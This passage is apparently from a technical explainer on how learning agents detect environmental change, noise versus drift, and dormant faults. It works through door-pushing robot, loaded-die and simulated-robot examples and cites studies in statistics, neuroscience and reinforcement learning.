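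Exchangeability is also a strong assumption for an agent, because its next state depends on its current state and action. At a single door, the robot can satisfy this assumption by ranking each push only against earlier pushes in the same state, if the outcomes of those pushes are independent. The assumption fails more seriously for deployed language models. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, points out that users adapt to earlier answers, and that tools and updates change what the system receives and produces.

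### Which signal to watch

All of these methods can run on the agent's full observations or on a single score computed from them. Surprisal is a popular score because it works for any model that gives probabilities, however many actions the agent has. Detectors built on learned world models often use similar scores. But a score can discard the evidence for a change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that replacing observations with a score never increases D, and that D stays the same only if the score determines the likelihood ratio.

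The loss can be total, as with a loaded die. Under the model of a fair die, every face has a probability of 1/6 and a surprisal of ln 6. If sixes start coming up a quarter of the time and the other faces 15% of the time each, the surprisal of every roll is still ln 6. The signal is the same before and after the change, so its D is zero, and no threshold or waiting time will let the agent detect the change. The typical-set test fails for the same reason, since the average surprisal always equals the entropy. In a conformal detector that uses surprisal as the score, all the rolls tie, so the p-value is only the random number that breaks the tie.

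An agent that records the faces can detect the change. If it knows the new probabilities, the evidence per roll is

D = 0.25 × ln(0.25 × 6) + 0.75 × ln(0.15 × 6) = 0.0223

and the formula gives about 309 rolls at a γ of 1,000. As with small changes at the door, a CUSUM with its threshold set for that γ is faster, at roughly 100 rolls.

An agent that doesn't know the new probabilities needs more rolls. Suppose it knows that one face now comes up a quarter of the time, but not which face. It can average the likelihood ratios for the six possibilities. Since the correct one then has a weight of only 1/6, the agent needs up to ln 6 more evidence, or about 80 more rolls, which brings the total to about 389.

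If the agent knows nothing about how the die is loaded, it has to learn five probabilities, since the sixth follows from the others. Errors in an estimate from n rolls reduce the evidence by about 2.5/n per roll, while the loaded die provides only 0.0223 per roll. The agent's estimate therefore predicts worse on average than the fair-die model until the agent has seen about 112 rolls from the loaded die. If the agent starts by treating all possible loadings as equally likely, the average evidence reaches ln 1000 only after about 760 rolls.

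The blind spot covers any shift of probability between outcomes that were equally likely under the old model. In Monopoly, for example, a total of 4 has the same surprisal as a total of 10. If both dice are loaded towards six as described above, the totals shift upwards, but surprisal keeps only about 29% of the evidence. The table gives the formula's delay at a γ of 1,000 for a detector that knows the new model.

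| Change | Watching outcomes | Watching surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Door drops from 90% to 60% | 22 pushes | 22 pushes |
| Both Monopoly dice loaded, player sees only the total | 241 rolls | 825 rolls |
| One die loaded | 309 rolls | Never |

Surprisal loses no information about the door because success and failure have different surprisals. If the agent expected the door to open 50% of the time, the two surprisals would be equal and would not reveal a change, as with the die. The agent can detect such changes by tracking the transitions themselves, with a separate record for each state and action, but it then has many more probabilities to learn, and each record grows slowly.

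### Watching reward instead of the model

An agent can also monitor its reward, the measure of how well it is doing its task. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) does this for an agent that repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payoffs. Instead of a model of the world, the agent tracks the run length of each option's rewards, meaning the time since they last changed. Reward responds to any change that hurts the agent, including changes in things its model leaves out.

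But a change can take a long time to affect reward. Suppose the robot's schedule has enough spare time that a delivery is late only if the door fails five times in a row. This happens once in 100,000 deliveries before the door's success rate drops to 60%, and about once in 98 afterwards. A robot that records only whether it was on time gets almost no evidence of the drop until its first late delivery, which takes 98 deliveries on average. A CUSUM that records each push detects the drop after about 14 pushes, or eight or nine deliveries.

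Boult and colleagues found a stronger version of this effect in CartPole, a standard control problem in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced. The agent sees the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation speed, but not gravity, the masses or the strength of the push. The researchers used a fixed controller that simulates a push in each direction with a physical model and picks the one that should leave the pole closer to upright. They then changed the hidden values without updating the controller's model.

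Sizeable changes in gravity or in the force of the push did not hurt the controller's performance. It failed only at the extremes, where the push was too weak to counter gravity or so strong that a single push tipped the pole past the limit. A constant sideways force on the cart did hurt performance, and larger forces hurt it more. Boult and colleagues explain that a sideways force directly changes which push is right. Gravity probably matters less because it changes how far the pole moves but rarely which push is better. The controller's predictions did get worse as the force of the push moved away from the assumed value, so an agent that monitored its model could have noticed a change that didn't show in its reward.

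A real change that doesn't affect how well the agent does its task is usually called a *nuisance novelty*, though definitions differ. Boult and colleagues call it a "managed novelty", and use "nuisance" for cases where regret calculated from the true state of the world disagrees with regret calculated from observations. *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D* (Boult, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) gives a practical test, using a later version of CartPole with three dimensions and moving obstacles. A change is a nuisance if the agent's performance stays within two standard deviations of normal but the outside judge's regret does not. The paper's agent combined 64 measures, 21 of them prediction errors, and in blind tests it detected nearly all of the other novelties and many of the nuisances.

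The case for ignoring such changes is that the agent has nothing to gain from reacting. The CartPole controller already balances the pole about as well as possible, so a better estimate of gravity can't improve its score. Reacting also risks replacing a working model with a worse one, and each extra signal the agent monitors brings more false alarms.

An agent has reason to notice even harmless changes because it can't know in advance which ones will stay harmless. Boult and colleagues warn that novel states may affect a task in unpredictable ways. If the cart's motor loses half its strength, the pole may stay up today, but a little more wear could make balancing impossible, with no earlier drop in reward. The weak motor could also matter immediately if the agent's next task is to move the cart quickly across the track.

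A planning agent seems to have more reason to notice changes, because an alarm doesn't have to change its behaviour. Once it has enough data for a new model, it can recompute its plan and check whether the best action is different. If it isn't, the agent has used some computation on a nuisance novelty, and its model is more accurate for the next task. Xie likewise suggests a range of responses for language-model systems, from recalibration or a human review to suspending a feature.

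## How can an agent tell noise from change while it is still learning?

Most of the detectors described so far compare new outcomes with a model the agent already has. A robot that has just arrived in a building has no such model. It has to use the same pushes both to learn how often a door opens and to check whether the door has changed, so it can later mistake an error in its early estimate for a change in the door.

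Suppose a door has always opened on 85% of pushes. The robot has about a 22% chance of seeing at most five failures in its first 50 pushes and so estimating a success rate of 90% or more. If it estimates 90% and uses the rule that signals a change after three straight failures, it will expect a false alarm about every 1,110 pushes but get one about every 347.

More pushes would correct the estimate if the door stayed the same. But if its behaviour keeps shifting a little, older pushes gradually predict the next one less well, and the robot has to decide how much each new outcome should change its estimate.

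### Why noise and drift call for opposite responses

Suppose the robot times how long a heavy door takes to open. The typical time shifts as the hinge dries out and the weather changes, which is called *drift*. Each measurement also differs from the typical time because the robot grips the handle slightly differently on each push, and this scatter is noise. Let v be the variance of the change in the typical time from one push to the next, and s the variance of the noise.

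The robot keeps an estimate of the typical time and corrects it after each push:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (measurement − old estimate)

The difference in brackets is the *prediction error*, and K is the *learning rate*, a number between 0 and 1. A robot with K at 0 never learns, and one with K at 1 uses only the last measurement.

If the robot knows v and s, and both kinds of variation follow bell curves, it can get the best K from the *Kalman filter*, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, set out its equations. Let w be the variance of the error in the robot's estimate after its last update. Drift adds v before the next push, so

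K = (w + v) / (w + v + s)

This is the share of the expected squared prediction error that comes from the robot's uncertainty about the typical time. The rest is noise, which can't teach it anything. The update then reduces the uncertainty:

new w = (1 − K)(w + v)

After many pushes w settles at a constant value. Write P for w + v. The first equation gives P = sK/(1 − K). The second gives w = (1 − K)P, so v = P − w = KP. Combining the two yields

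K² / (1 − K) = v / s

The best learning rate therefore depends only on the ratio of drift variance to noise variance. If the drift variance is 1% of the noise variance, K is 0.095, so the robot should move its estimate by less than a tenth of each error. If the two variances are equal, K is 0.62. With no drift, K shrinks towards zero as measurements accumulate, and the estimate becomes their plain average.

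The average squared prediction error is s/(1 − K), which rises with both drift and noise. The table gives the results of both formulas for the four combinations of variances in Piray and Daw's simulations.

| Drift variance v | Noise variance s | Best learning rate K | Average squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.33 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.50 | 6.0 |

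Starting from the first row, more drift or more noise makes the robot's predictions worse, but the robot should learn faster if drift has increased and more slowly if noise has. It can't tell which has increased from the size of its errors. A door with v = 1 and s = 1 and a door with v = 0.005 and s = 2.5 both produce an average squared error of about 2.6, but the best learning rate is 0.62 for the first and 0.044 for the second.

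Confusing these two doors increases the robot's error, especially when it treats the drifting door as noisy. A robot that uses 0.62 at the noisy door has squared errors about 39% larger than necessary. One that uses 0.044 at the drifting door has squared errors nearly five times larger than necessary, because its estimate lags far behind the drift.

### The order of the errors

Noise and drift leave different patterns in the order of the measurements. The change from one measurement to the next is the drift between them, plus the new noise, minus the old noise. A measurement that is too high by chance makes the change before it too large and the change after it too small. Noise therefore makes successive changes tend to go in opposite directions, while drift doesn't, because each step of drift is independent of the last. In symbols,

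variance of a change = v + 2s

covariance of two successive changes = −s

The robot can estimate the noise as minus the covariance, and the drift as the variance plus twice the covariance. The correlation between successive changes is −s/(v + 2s), which runs from −0.5 when there is only noise to 0 when there is only drift. For the four rows of the table it is −0.40, −0.29, −0.46 and −0.40. Piray and Daw describe the same fact in terms of the measurements themselves, saying that drift makes each one more like the one before it and noise makes it less so.

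The robot can also check its learning rate K by looking at its prediction errors. At the best K, successive errors are uncorrelated. They tend to have the same sign when K is too low, because the estimate lags behind a moving door, and to alternate in sign when K is too high, because the estimate follows the noise.

Very slow drift is hard to detect this way. If the drift variance is 1% of the noise variance, the correlation is −0.4975 instead of −0.5, and the robot would need about 80,000 measurements just to reduce the sampling error to the size of that difference. Comparing measurements that are further apart works better. The average squared difference between measurements m pushes apart is mv + 2s, so with s = 1 and v = 0.01, it is 3 for measurements 100 pushes apart, compared with 2 if there were no drift. But this requires a long record, and the rate of drift may change during that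 time.

A sudden jump produces one large change that the next measurement doesn't reverse, whereas after a one-off disturbance the next measurement returns to normal.

### How people respond to changing rewards

Psychologists have tested whether people adjust their learning rates the way a Kalman filter does. They usually call the speed of change *volatility*, and some call noise *stochasticity*.

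In Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues' *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (2007), 18 people chose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle, only one of which was correct on each trial. During a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. During a volatile phase of 170 trials, one color was correct 80% of the time, and that color switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants had the volatile phase first. The researchers fitted a learning rate to each person's choices in each phase and found higher rates in the volatile phase (t(17) = 2.91, p < 0.005).

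They also built a Bayesian learner that estimated the odds and the volatility together, with no learning rate to fit. It predicted people's choices better than models with one or two fitted learning rates per person. Its calculations show that a sensible learner can remain undecided for many trials after a change. In one run, the chance of blue fell to 20% after 120 stable trials. After 15 trials at the new odds, the learner still gave substantial probability both to no change and to a changing world in which the odds had dropped. It took about 25 more trials to become confident of the new odds, and it still estimated a higher chance of further change than it had before the drop.

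Evidence for this effect from small studies is mixed. When Behrens and colleagues repeated the task in a brain scanner, with 60 trials per phase, the difference in learning rates was only a trend. *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* estimated a learning rate for every trial in a similar design and found no difference between the phases (F(1,51) = 0.01, p = 0.919). It suggests that the unequal number of trials per phase may be responsible. In *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, learning rates rose overall with volatility, but people did not clearly distinguish low volatility from none.

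The rectangle experiment also can't show whether people separate change from noise. Piray and Daw point out that the variance of a right-or-wrong outcome depends only on its probability, so the experimenter can't raise the noise while keeping the odds fixed.

### Change points and two kinds of uncertainty

In a second group of experiments, people predict a number. Nassar, Wilson and colleagues (2010), in *An Approximately Bayesian Delta-Rule Model Explains the Dynamics of Belief Updating*, start from the principle that a surprise should carry more weight if a real change caused it. In this group of experiments, as Piray and Daw describe them, the true value occasionally jumps, and the amount of noise around it differs between blocks of trials. People learned more slowly in the noisier blocks.

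*Functional brain network reconfiguration during learning in a dynamic environment* gives the model's equations for a task in which people place a bucket where they expect the next bag to fall, on a scale from 0 to 300. The learning rate is

K = Ω + (1 − Ω) × τ

Here Ω is the probability that the true position has just jumped, and τ is the *relative uncertainty*, which is higher the less the person has learned about the current position. K is 1 if a jump is certain, so the old estimate is ignored, and equals τ if a jump is impossible. τ falls as the person sees more bags.

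The jump probability comes from Bayes' rule. If the hazard rate is H and a jump can land anywhere on the scale with equal probability, then

Ω = (H/300) / (H/300 + N × (1 − H))

where N is the height, at the bag's position, of the bell curve that the old estimate predicts. Suppose H is 1 in 10 and a bag lands 40 units from the bucket. If the bell curve has a standard deviation of 10, the chance of a jump is about 97%. If the standard deviation is 25, the same miss gives a chance of about 8%. A person who has misjudged the noise will therefore misjudge the jump as well.

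According to *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment*, earlier studies had called Ω *unexpected uncertainty*. The term comes from a theory in *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention* (Yu and Dayan, 2005), which proposes that the brain chemical acetylcholine signals *expected uncertainty*, the known unreliability of a cue, and that noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty, the suspicion that the situation has changed.

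They illustrate this with a simulated task. Several coloured arrows point left or right before a target appears, and only one colour predicts the target's side. That colour, and how often it is right, change without notice. In their model, each signal is a number between 0 and 1, and the learner should assume a change if

noradrenaline > acetylcholine / (0.5 + acetylcholine)

If the cue is wrong 1% of the time, the threshold is about 0.02, so a single miss can be enough to infer a change. If the cue is wrong 30% of the time, the threshold is 0.375, and the learner should attribute a single miss to chance.

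When Yu and Dayan halved the acetylcholine signal in the simulation, the learner underestimated the noise and often detected changes that hadn't happened. When they halved noradrenaline, it kept using the old cue. Halving both did less harm than halving either one, because lower acetylcholine reduced the threshold for detecting a change, which partly made up for the weaker noradrenaline signal.

Yu and Dayan's account is a theory, supported by simulations and by its fit to earlier experiments. In one, rats given a drug that raises noradrenaline adapted faster when the useful cues in a maze switched from spatial to visual. They stress that such animals don't learn faster in general, since the same readiness to see change can hurt them in other situations. A later drug study in people proposes similar roles for the two chemicals, according to its abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Three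 Brain Chemicals Affect How We Handle Uncertainty*.

### Mistaking noise for change, and change for noise

Piray and Daw argue that a learner has to estimate noise and drift together, because a mistake about one causes the opposite mistake about the other. They built a model that estimates both, then disabled each part in turn. Without noise estimation, the model attributed all scatter to drift, so it learned faster in noisier conditions, when it should have learned more slowly. Without drift estimation, it treated change as noise and learned more slowly when the world changed faster.

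The full model also accounts for two results from animal training that had seemed to conflict. In one, rats learned that a tone predicted a moderate shock. Some then heard a few tones without a shock, and these rats learned faster when the shock later became stronger. In the other, animals received a reward after every cue or after only half of them. When the rewards ended, those rewarded every time stopped responding sooner.

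In the model, an abrupt surprise after a steady record raises the estimate of drift, while outcomes that have always been irregular raise the estimate of noise. The second result also follows from likelihood ratios. If an animal has always received a reward, the first missing one would be impossible unless something had changed. If it received a reward half the time, each missing reward doubles the likelihood ratio in favor of rewards having stopped, so it takes ten in a row to reach a ratio of 1,000.

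Two recent experiments disagree about how well people distinguish noise from change. In Pulcu and Browning's *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (2025), 70 people chose between two shapes whose wins and losses varied in size. The researchers varied noise and volatility independently over six blocks of 60 trials. People learned faster when volatility was high, but noise had no significant overall effect (F(1,696) = 0.63, p = 0.43). When volatility was low, people learned faster with more noise, as if they had mistaken it for change.

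A Bayesian model given the same outcomes correctly learned more slowly when noise rose. Removing its ability to track changes in noise made it perform much worse than people did. Pulcu and Browning reproduced the human pattern by making the model's estimates coarser, so that it distinguished fewer levels of noise and volatility. They conclude that people adapt to noise, but to an imprecise estimate of it. They also note that earlier studies found slower learning under noise mainly when the task made the noise level explicit or when the jumps were much larger than the noise.

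In the preprint *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, Fang and Piray (2026) report the opposite result from a much larger sample. In an online game, 2,532 people moved a bucket to catch bags of coins that a hidden bird dropped. On average they learned faster when the bird moved more (t(2531) = 10.72) and more slowly when wind scattered the bags more (t(2531) = −22.06). Both effects appeared again in a second experiment, in which 723 people did tasks with only two possible outcomes.

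The instructions may explain part of the disagreement. Fang and Piray told participants that the bird and the wind were separate sources of variation, so people knew there were two things to estimate, though not how large each was. Participants in the other study also had to follow wins and losses at the same time, each with its own noise and volatility.

Even in the large study, many people made the mistakes Piray and Daw predicted. Fang and Piray classed 349 people as blind to noise, because they learned faster when noise rose, and 315 as blind to volatility. Only 526 met the strict criteria for handling both correctly, and the rest fitted none of the three groups. Each person's estimates came from just four blocks, so some labels probably reflect chance. Noise-blind people scored somewhat higher than volatility-blind people on anxiety and depression, and somewhat lower on gambling and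 related problems.

According to *Demystifying excessively volatile human learning*, people also tend to assume by default that the statistics of their surroundings change abruptly, even when they are stable. Yu and Cohen suggest that this assumption explains why people respond faster to a stimulus that continues a recent pattern in a random sequence. The assumption is wrong in a laboratory task with fixed odds, but it may be reasonable elsewhere. In the two-door example, learning too slowly was far worse than learning too fast.

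### Randomness and ignorance in a learned model

Yu and Dayan note that expected uncertainty comes from both randomness in the task, which experience cannot remove, and the learner's ignorance, which shrinks as data accumulate. Machine learning researchers call these *aleatoric* and *epistemic* uncertainty. An agent looking for change needs to separate them, because an outcome may surprise it simply because it has never learned about that part of the world.

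A common way to estimate ignorance is to train an *ensemble*, several models that start from different random settings or see different samples of the data. Where data are plentiful the models should agree, and where data are scarce their guesses should differ. Suppose five models each predict the chance that a door will open. If p is a model's prediction, the total variance splits into two parts:

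variance of the outcome = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p across the models

If all five predict 50%, the first part is 0.25 and the second is zero, so the door behaves like a coin toss. If they predict 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 0.25, but 0.08 of it comes from disagreement. In that case, the robot should expect to learn something by pushing the door.

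After thousands of pushes on a familiar door, all five models will predict a 90% chance that it opens. They will still agree on 90% on the day it jams, so the agent has to detect the change from the gap between their prediction and the outcomes. Disagreement helps the agent decide when to discount that gap, because a large error is weak evidence of change at a door the models disagree about. This can fail if the models were all trained on the same narrow set of data and happen to make similar predictions outside it.

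### A test built into a world model

A *world model* is a neural network that learns to predict an agent's next observation from its past observations and action. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for change that uses only the model's predictions and has no threshold to set. The paper mainly uses DreamerV2, which compresses each image into a short code for the state of the world and keeps a running summary of the history.

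The model can predict the current code from four different sets of information, each of which gives a probability distribution:

| Label | What the model uses |
|---|---|
| F | The history and the current image |
| H | The history alone |
| I | The current image, with a blank history |
| B | A blank history and no image |

The agent treats an observation as normal if

KL(F‖H) ≤ KL(F‖B) − KL(F‖I)

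and otherwise flags it as novel. KL(F‖H) is the KL divergence of F from H, which measures how far the new image shifted the prediction that the model made from the history. The right-hand side measures how much closer the image alone comes to the full answer than no information does.

An observation can fail the test in two ways. If the image is a worse guide than no information, the right-hand side is negative, and the agent flags the observation whatever the history predicted, because a KL divergence can't be negative. Otherwise, the agent flags it if the history predicted the state too badly. When the image alone identifies the state, KL(F‖I) is zero and the test just compares H with B, so the history has to predict the state at least as well as the model would with no information.

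This comparison is too strict for a world with random outcomes. Suppose the image clearly shows whether the door is open, and the model gives "closed" a probability of 40% with no information but only 10% when it knows the robot has just pushed the 90% door. Every failure would break the rule, so the robot would raise a false alarm on one push in ten at an unchanged door. The test treats each step separately and doesn't add up evidence as CUSUM does, so it suits worlds in which a well-trained model can predict almost every outcome.

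Zollicoffer and colleagues tested it in such conditions on small grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robots. They trained each agent in the normal version, then ran it for 300 episodes in each altered version. The main comparison was with RIQN, which predicts each feature of the next observation with an ensemble (here of five models) and runs a CUSUM on the distance between the predictions and the real values. The table gives some of the average delays in steps, with the *AUC* in brackets. The AUC is the chance that a changed step gets a higher score than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

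| Change | World-model test | RIQN |
|---|---|---|
| Atari Freeway, cars become invisible | 0.01 or less (at least 0.99) | 2.9 (0.94) |
| Atari Boxing, one-armed boxer | 53 (0.71) | 348 (0.51) |
| Atari Seaquest, altered gravity | 46 (0.95) | 157 (0.39) |
| Cart-pole robot, altered damping, milder version | 20 (0.78) | 5.3 (0.54) |
| Four-legged robot, altered damping, milder version | 90 (0.51) | 94 (0.43) |

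The test had a false-positive rate of at most 1% in every unchanged environment. RIQN's averaged 31% on the Atari games and 28% on the simulated robots, even after the researchers tuned its settings. On the cart-pole robot, RIQN's rate was as high as 68%, which explains its short detection delays there, because a detector that raises alarms most of the time will raise one soon after any change. The test's 1% rate is low, but if it applies to single steps, it still allows about one false alarm every 100 steps.

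The test did worst on changes that affect how a body moves but not how the scene looks. For the four-legged robot with altered damping, it scored barely better than guessing. The test also depends on how well the model has learned. Zollicoffer and colleagues found that early in training it flagged every new observation as novel. A transformer-based version took 3 to 13 steps to detect changes in Freeway that the DreamerV2 version detected almost immediately.

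Gaps in the agent's experience can cause false alarms even after training. In one grid world, the agent had learned to go through a door from left to right and had almost never looked back at it. The researchers then disabled the goal. The agent began on the far side of the door and flagged the back of the door, which was unfamiliar but unchanged, instead of the disabled goal. Its accuracy was 49%, which rose to 91% when the researchers trained it from both sides. A designer can fill a gap like this only after noticing it, and a large world has many more situations than an agent can encounter in training.

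### Watching the model's own errors over time

*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) adds up evidence across steps instead of testing each step alone. The paper uses DreamerV3, a successor to DreamerV2, which keeps training while it acts. The detector tracks the model's *dynamics loss*, which is the gap between predictions made with and without the latest observation. This gap is also the left-hand side of the earlier test.

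This loss changes even in a stable world, because the agent is still learning. A detector with a fixed baseline would therefore raise false alarms in response to the agent's own progress. Yang compares each reading with the 100 or so before it, leaving out the most recent few. The detector subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation to get a score z, and then updates a CUSUM:

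S = max(0, previous S + z − 0.5)

It raises an alarm when S exceeds 8. Subtracting 0.5 gives the log likelihood ratio for a bell curve whose average has risen by one standard deviation. If the readings were independent and the baseline exact, a threshold of 8 would keep false alarms at least e⁸, or about 2,980, readings apart on average.

The baseline, an average of 100 readings, is typically off by about a tenth of a standard deviation. If it is too low by that amount, the guarantee falls from 2,980 readings to about 600. Smoothing also makes the readings overlap, which weakens the guarantee further. Yang leaves tuning the detector to a chosen false-alarm rate for later work.

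The tests used a simulated walking robot, with one reading every 100 frames. In all three runs, the detector raised no alarm before gravity doubled and raised one within 200 to 1,000 frames afterward (about two to ten readings). If those runs had 40,000 frames before the shift, like the paper's other runs, the detector had about 1,000 readings in total on which it could have raised a false alarm. By the rule of three, the absence of false alarms in that many readings shows only that the false alarm rate is below about one in 340 readings.

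Yang then compared three responses to the change. The first agent kept training on all its stored data, the second reset its model of the dynamics, and the third kept its model but discarded all but the latest 10,000 stored steps. The figures are average rewards per episode over the first 30,000 frames and over the next 60,000.

| Change | Period | Keep everything | Reset the model | Discard old data |
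|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | First 30,000 frames | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Gravity doubled | Next 60,000 frames | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Motor strength halved | First 30,000 frames | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Motor strength halved | Next 60,000 frames | 173 | 440 | 467 |

Discarding old data gave the fastest recovery, although resetting the model did about as well by the later period. In these comparisons, each response began at the true moment of the change. In the gravity test, the agent recovered to the same level when the detector triggered the response instead.

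Discarding old data did harm when the change was smaller. When gravity increased by half, the agent that kept all its data returned to a reward of about 900 without help, while the one that discarded its data levelled off at about 716. The alarm was correct, but discarding the data was a mistake because most of it was still useful. These results all come from one task, with three runs that started from the same trained agent.

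### How a slow change can pass without an alarm

A baseline that updates as the agent learns also follows slow changes in the environment, so the agent can miss them. Suppose the door's success rate starts at 90% and falls by one percentage point every 100 pushes, and the robot estimates it from its last 200 pushes. Those pushes are about 100 pushes old on average, so the estimate is always about one point too high. At the start, the robot has to tell 89% from 90%, a difference too small for any useful detector to pick up at a γ of 1,000. After 3,000 pushes the door opens only 60% of the time, but the robot's estimate has fallen to 61%, so its latest outcomes still fit its model almost perfectly.

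Yang's detector has the same limit. The readings in its baseline are about 55 readings old on average, so if the loss climbs by 0.001 standard deviations per reading, the latest reading is only about 0.055 standard deviations above the baseline. The detector subtracts 0.5 each time, so S still tends to fall back to zero. The loss could rise by one standard deviation over 1,000 readings, or 100,000 frames, probably without an alarm. A sudden jump of the same size would add about 0.5 to S with each reading and trigger the alarm after about 16 readings. Yang says the detector is designed to ignore slow trends and leaves gradual change to future work.

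This may do little harm to planning. A robot that believes the door opens 61% of the time will choose nearly the right route, provided it recomputes its plan as the estimate falls. But responses that depend on the alarm don't happen, so nobody inspects the hinge, and a safety rule that stops the robot when its model fails never takes effect.

Mistaking a change for noise is worse, because the agent's predictions don't improve afterwards. In Yu and Dayan's simulation with noradrenaline halved, the learner failed to respond when the useful arrow changed colour for the second time. It kept following the old colour and gradually raised its estimate of how often that colour was wrong to account for the misses. Under the threshold formula, the higher estimate made it even harder for the learner to conclude that a change had occurred. A robot that attributes a jammed door to a noisy sensor can get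 stuck in the same way, because its learning rate falls as its estimate of the noise rises.

One remedy is to keep a frozen copy of an earlier model and compare the current model with it. In the example of the slowly failing door, the robot would compare its current estimate of 61% with the 90% it recorded 3,000 pushes earlier. With each estimate based on 200 pushes, the 29-point gap is about seven times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

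But a frozen copy eventually raises an alarm in any environment that naturally drifts at random. If a door's typical opening time drifts with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds per push, after 400 pushes it will typically be two seconds from its old value, even though the rate of drift hasn't changed. The robot can allow for this if it has estimated the normal rate of drift, but that estimate comes from the same record, and it would be too high if the hinge was already failing while the robot was learning.

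## How can the agent's own choices hide a change?

An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so no detector can reveal a change in something it never uses. Suppose a robot carries parcels to a laboratory. It can use a corridor, which always takes 60 seconds, or push a door that opens two times in ten. The robot arrives in 20 seconds if the door opens, but a failed push wastes 30 seconds before it has to take the corridor. The door route averages 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 90 = 76 seconds, so the robot always takes the corridor. A technician then repairs the door so that it opens nine times in ten. The door route would now average 27 seconds, but the robot keeps using the corridor, where nothing has changed.

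### How the policy sets the rate of evidence

An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. In the formula for the shortest delay, ln γ / D, Banerjee and colleagues average D over the agent's transitions, so it depends on the policy as well as on the change. They call this average the *information number* of a policy π:

I_π = the long-run average of ln [T₁(s, a, s′) / T₀(s, a, s′)]

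when the agent follows π in the changed world.

For the parcel robot, every trip down the corridor has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds nothing. A push at the door provides

D = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.146

and five straight successes are enough to reach a threshold of ln 1000. The table gives the formula's delay at a γ of 1,000 for robots that try the door more or less often.

| Share of trips on which the robot tries the door | Information per trip | Delay |
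|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never detects the repair |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0115 | 603 trips |
| 1 in 10 | 0.115 | 60 trips |
| All | 1.146 | 6 trips |

Before the repair, each try of the door wastes 16 seconds on average. After the repair, each trip down the corridor wastes 33 seconds, and a robot that never tries the door loses that time on every trip. If the robot tries the door on a share ε of its trips and a repair comes once in M trips, it loses about 16εM seconds to the tries and about 199/ε seconds to the delay in detecting the repair. The total loss is lowest when ε = √(12.4/M). With one repair per 10,000 trips, the robot should try the door on about 3.5% of trips, and it loses about 1.1 seconds per trip in total.

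The hidden change in this example is an improvement. If the corridor had become slower, the robot would have noticed, because it goes there every day. An agent that always picks the option that looks best keeps collecting data about that option, so it is prone to miss a neglected option getting better. It can also miss a neglected option getting worse, which does no harm until the agent needs that option.

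### Changes that leave no trace

Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call a change *dormant* under the agent's current policy if every sequence of states and actions is exactly as probable with the change as without it. The likelihood ratio of any record is then 1, and D is zero. The loaded die could be detected from a record of its faces, though not from surprisal. A dormant change leaves no evidence even in the full record, so a better statistic or a longer wait won't help.

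A change is dormant if the policy never reaches a state-action pair whose outcomes the change affects. The probability of a sequence is the product of the policy's probability of each action and the world's probability of each transition. A dormant change affects neither the policy nor the probability of any transition the agent goes through, so the product stays the same.

Nguyen and Huynh's main example is a weakened motor that delivers only a fraction of each command. If the current task always sends that motor a command of zero, the weakness has no effect, because any fraction of zero is zero. Similarly, weak brakes have no effect on a car cruising on a straight road with only its throttle. Game-playing agents have the same problem. For example, one Monopoly agent missed changes that its own play never triggered.

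Dormant changes are harder to find than the altered push in CartPole because they affect neither the agent's score nor the accuracy of its predictions. The altered push did make the predictions less accurate. Dormant changes start to matter when the agent gets a new task, such as an emergency stop, and there may be no time left to learn how the brakes behave.

Real policies may use a neglected part a little, but light use gives disproportionately little evidence of a change. If a motor's effect is proportional to the command and the noise is a bell curve of constant width, D grows with the square of the command. A policy that uses the motor at a tenth of its normal strength gets a hundredth of the evidence per step, so the agent takes 100 times as long to detect a change.

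### Testing the parts that the task doesn't use

The remedy is to use the neglected part on purpose. Nguyen and Huynh assume that the agent has a limited number of *probes*, which are short test movements, and must use them before it learns its next task. Their method works as follows:

1. The agent sends one motor a brief pulse and records how the body moves.
2. It subtracts the movement that its model predicts for a healthy motor, and measures how well the remainder matches the movement that it expects from a failing one.
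3. It sorts this score into one of five bands. It knows from earlier calibration how often each band occurs with and without a fault, so it can use Bayes' rule to update the probability that each motor has failed.
4. It picks the next probe by how much it should reduce the risk to future tasks, per unit of cost.
5. If the band favours a fault in the motor under test, the agent also uses the size of the response to estimate how much strength the motor has left.

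After an alarm, the agent can run up to two more probes to refine the estimate. It then prepares a corrected policy for every task it might get, with a lower limit on how well that policy should perform. If the limit is too low, it uses a fallback policy.

Nguyen and Huynh tested this on six simulated robots. Each robot's routine used a single motor, and in 80% of trials one of the other motors dropped to 35% of its strength. The robot could run a probe every five rounds, which allowed about five probes on average between the fault and the new task. The researchers adapted seven other ways of choosing probes, including random choice, to the same set-up. The table gives the share of faults that each approach detected.

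| Simulated robot | Motors that might fail | Random probes | Best of the seven rivals | Nguyen and Huynh's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 | 99% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Hopper | 2 | 88% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 8.5% | 33.5% | 75% |
| Walker2d | 5 | 30.5% | 77% | 73.5% |
| Ant | 7 | 8.5% | 32.5% | 55.5% |
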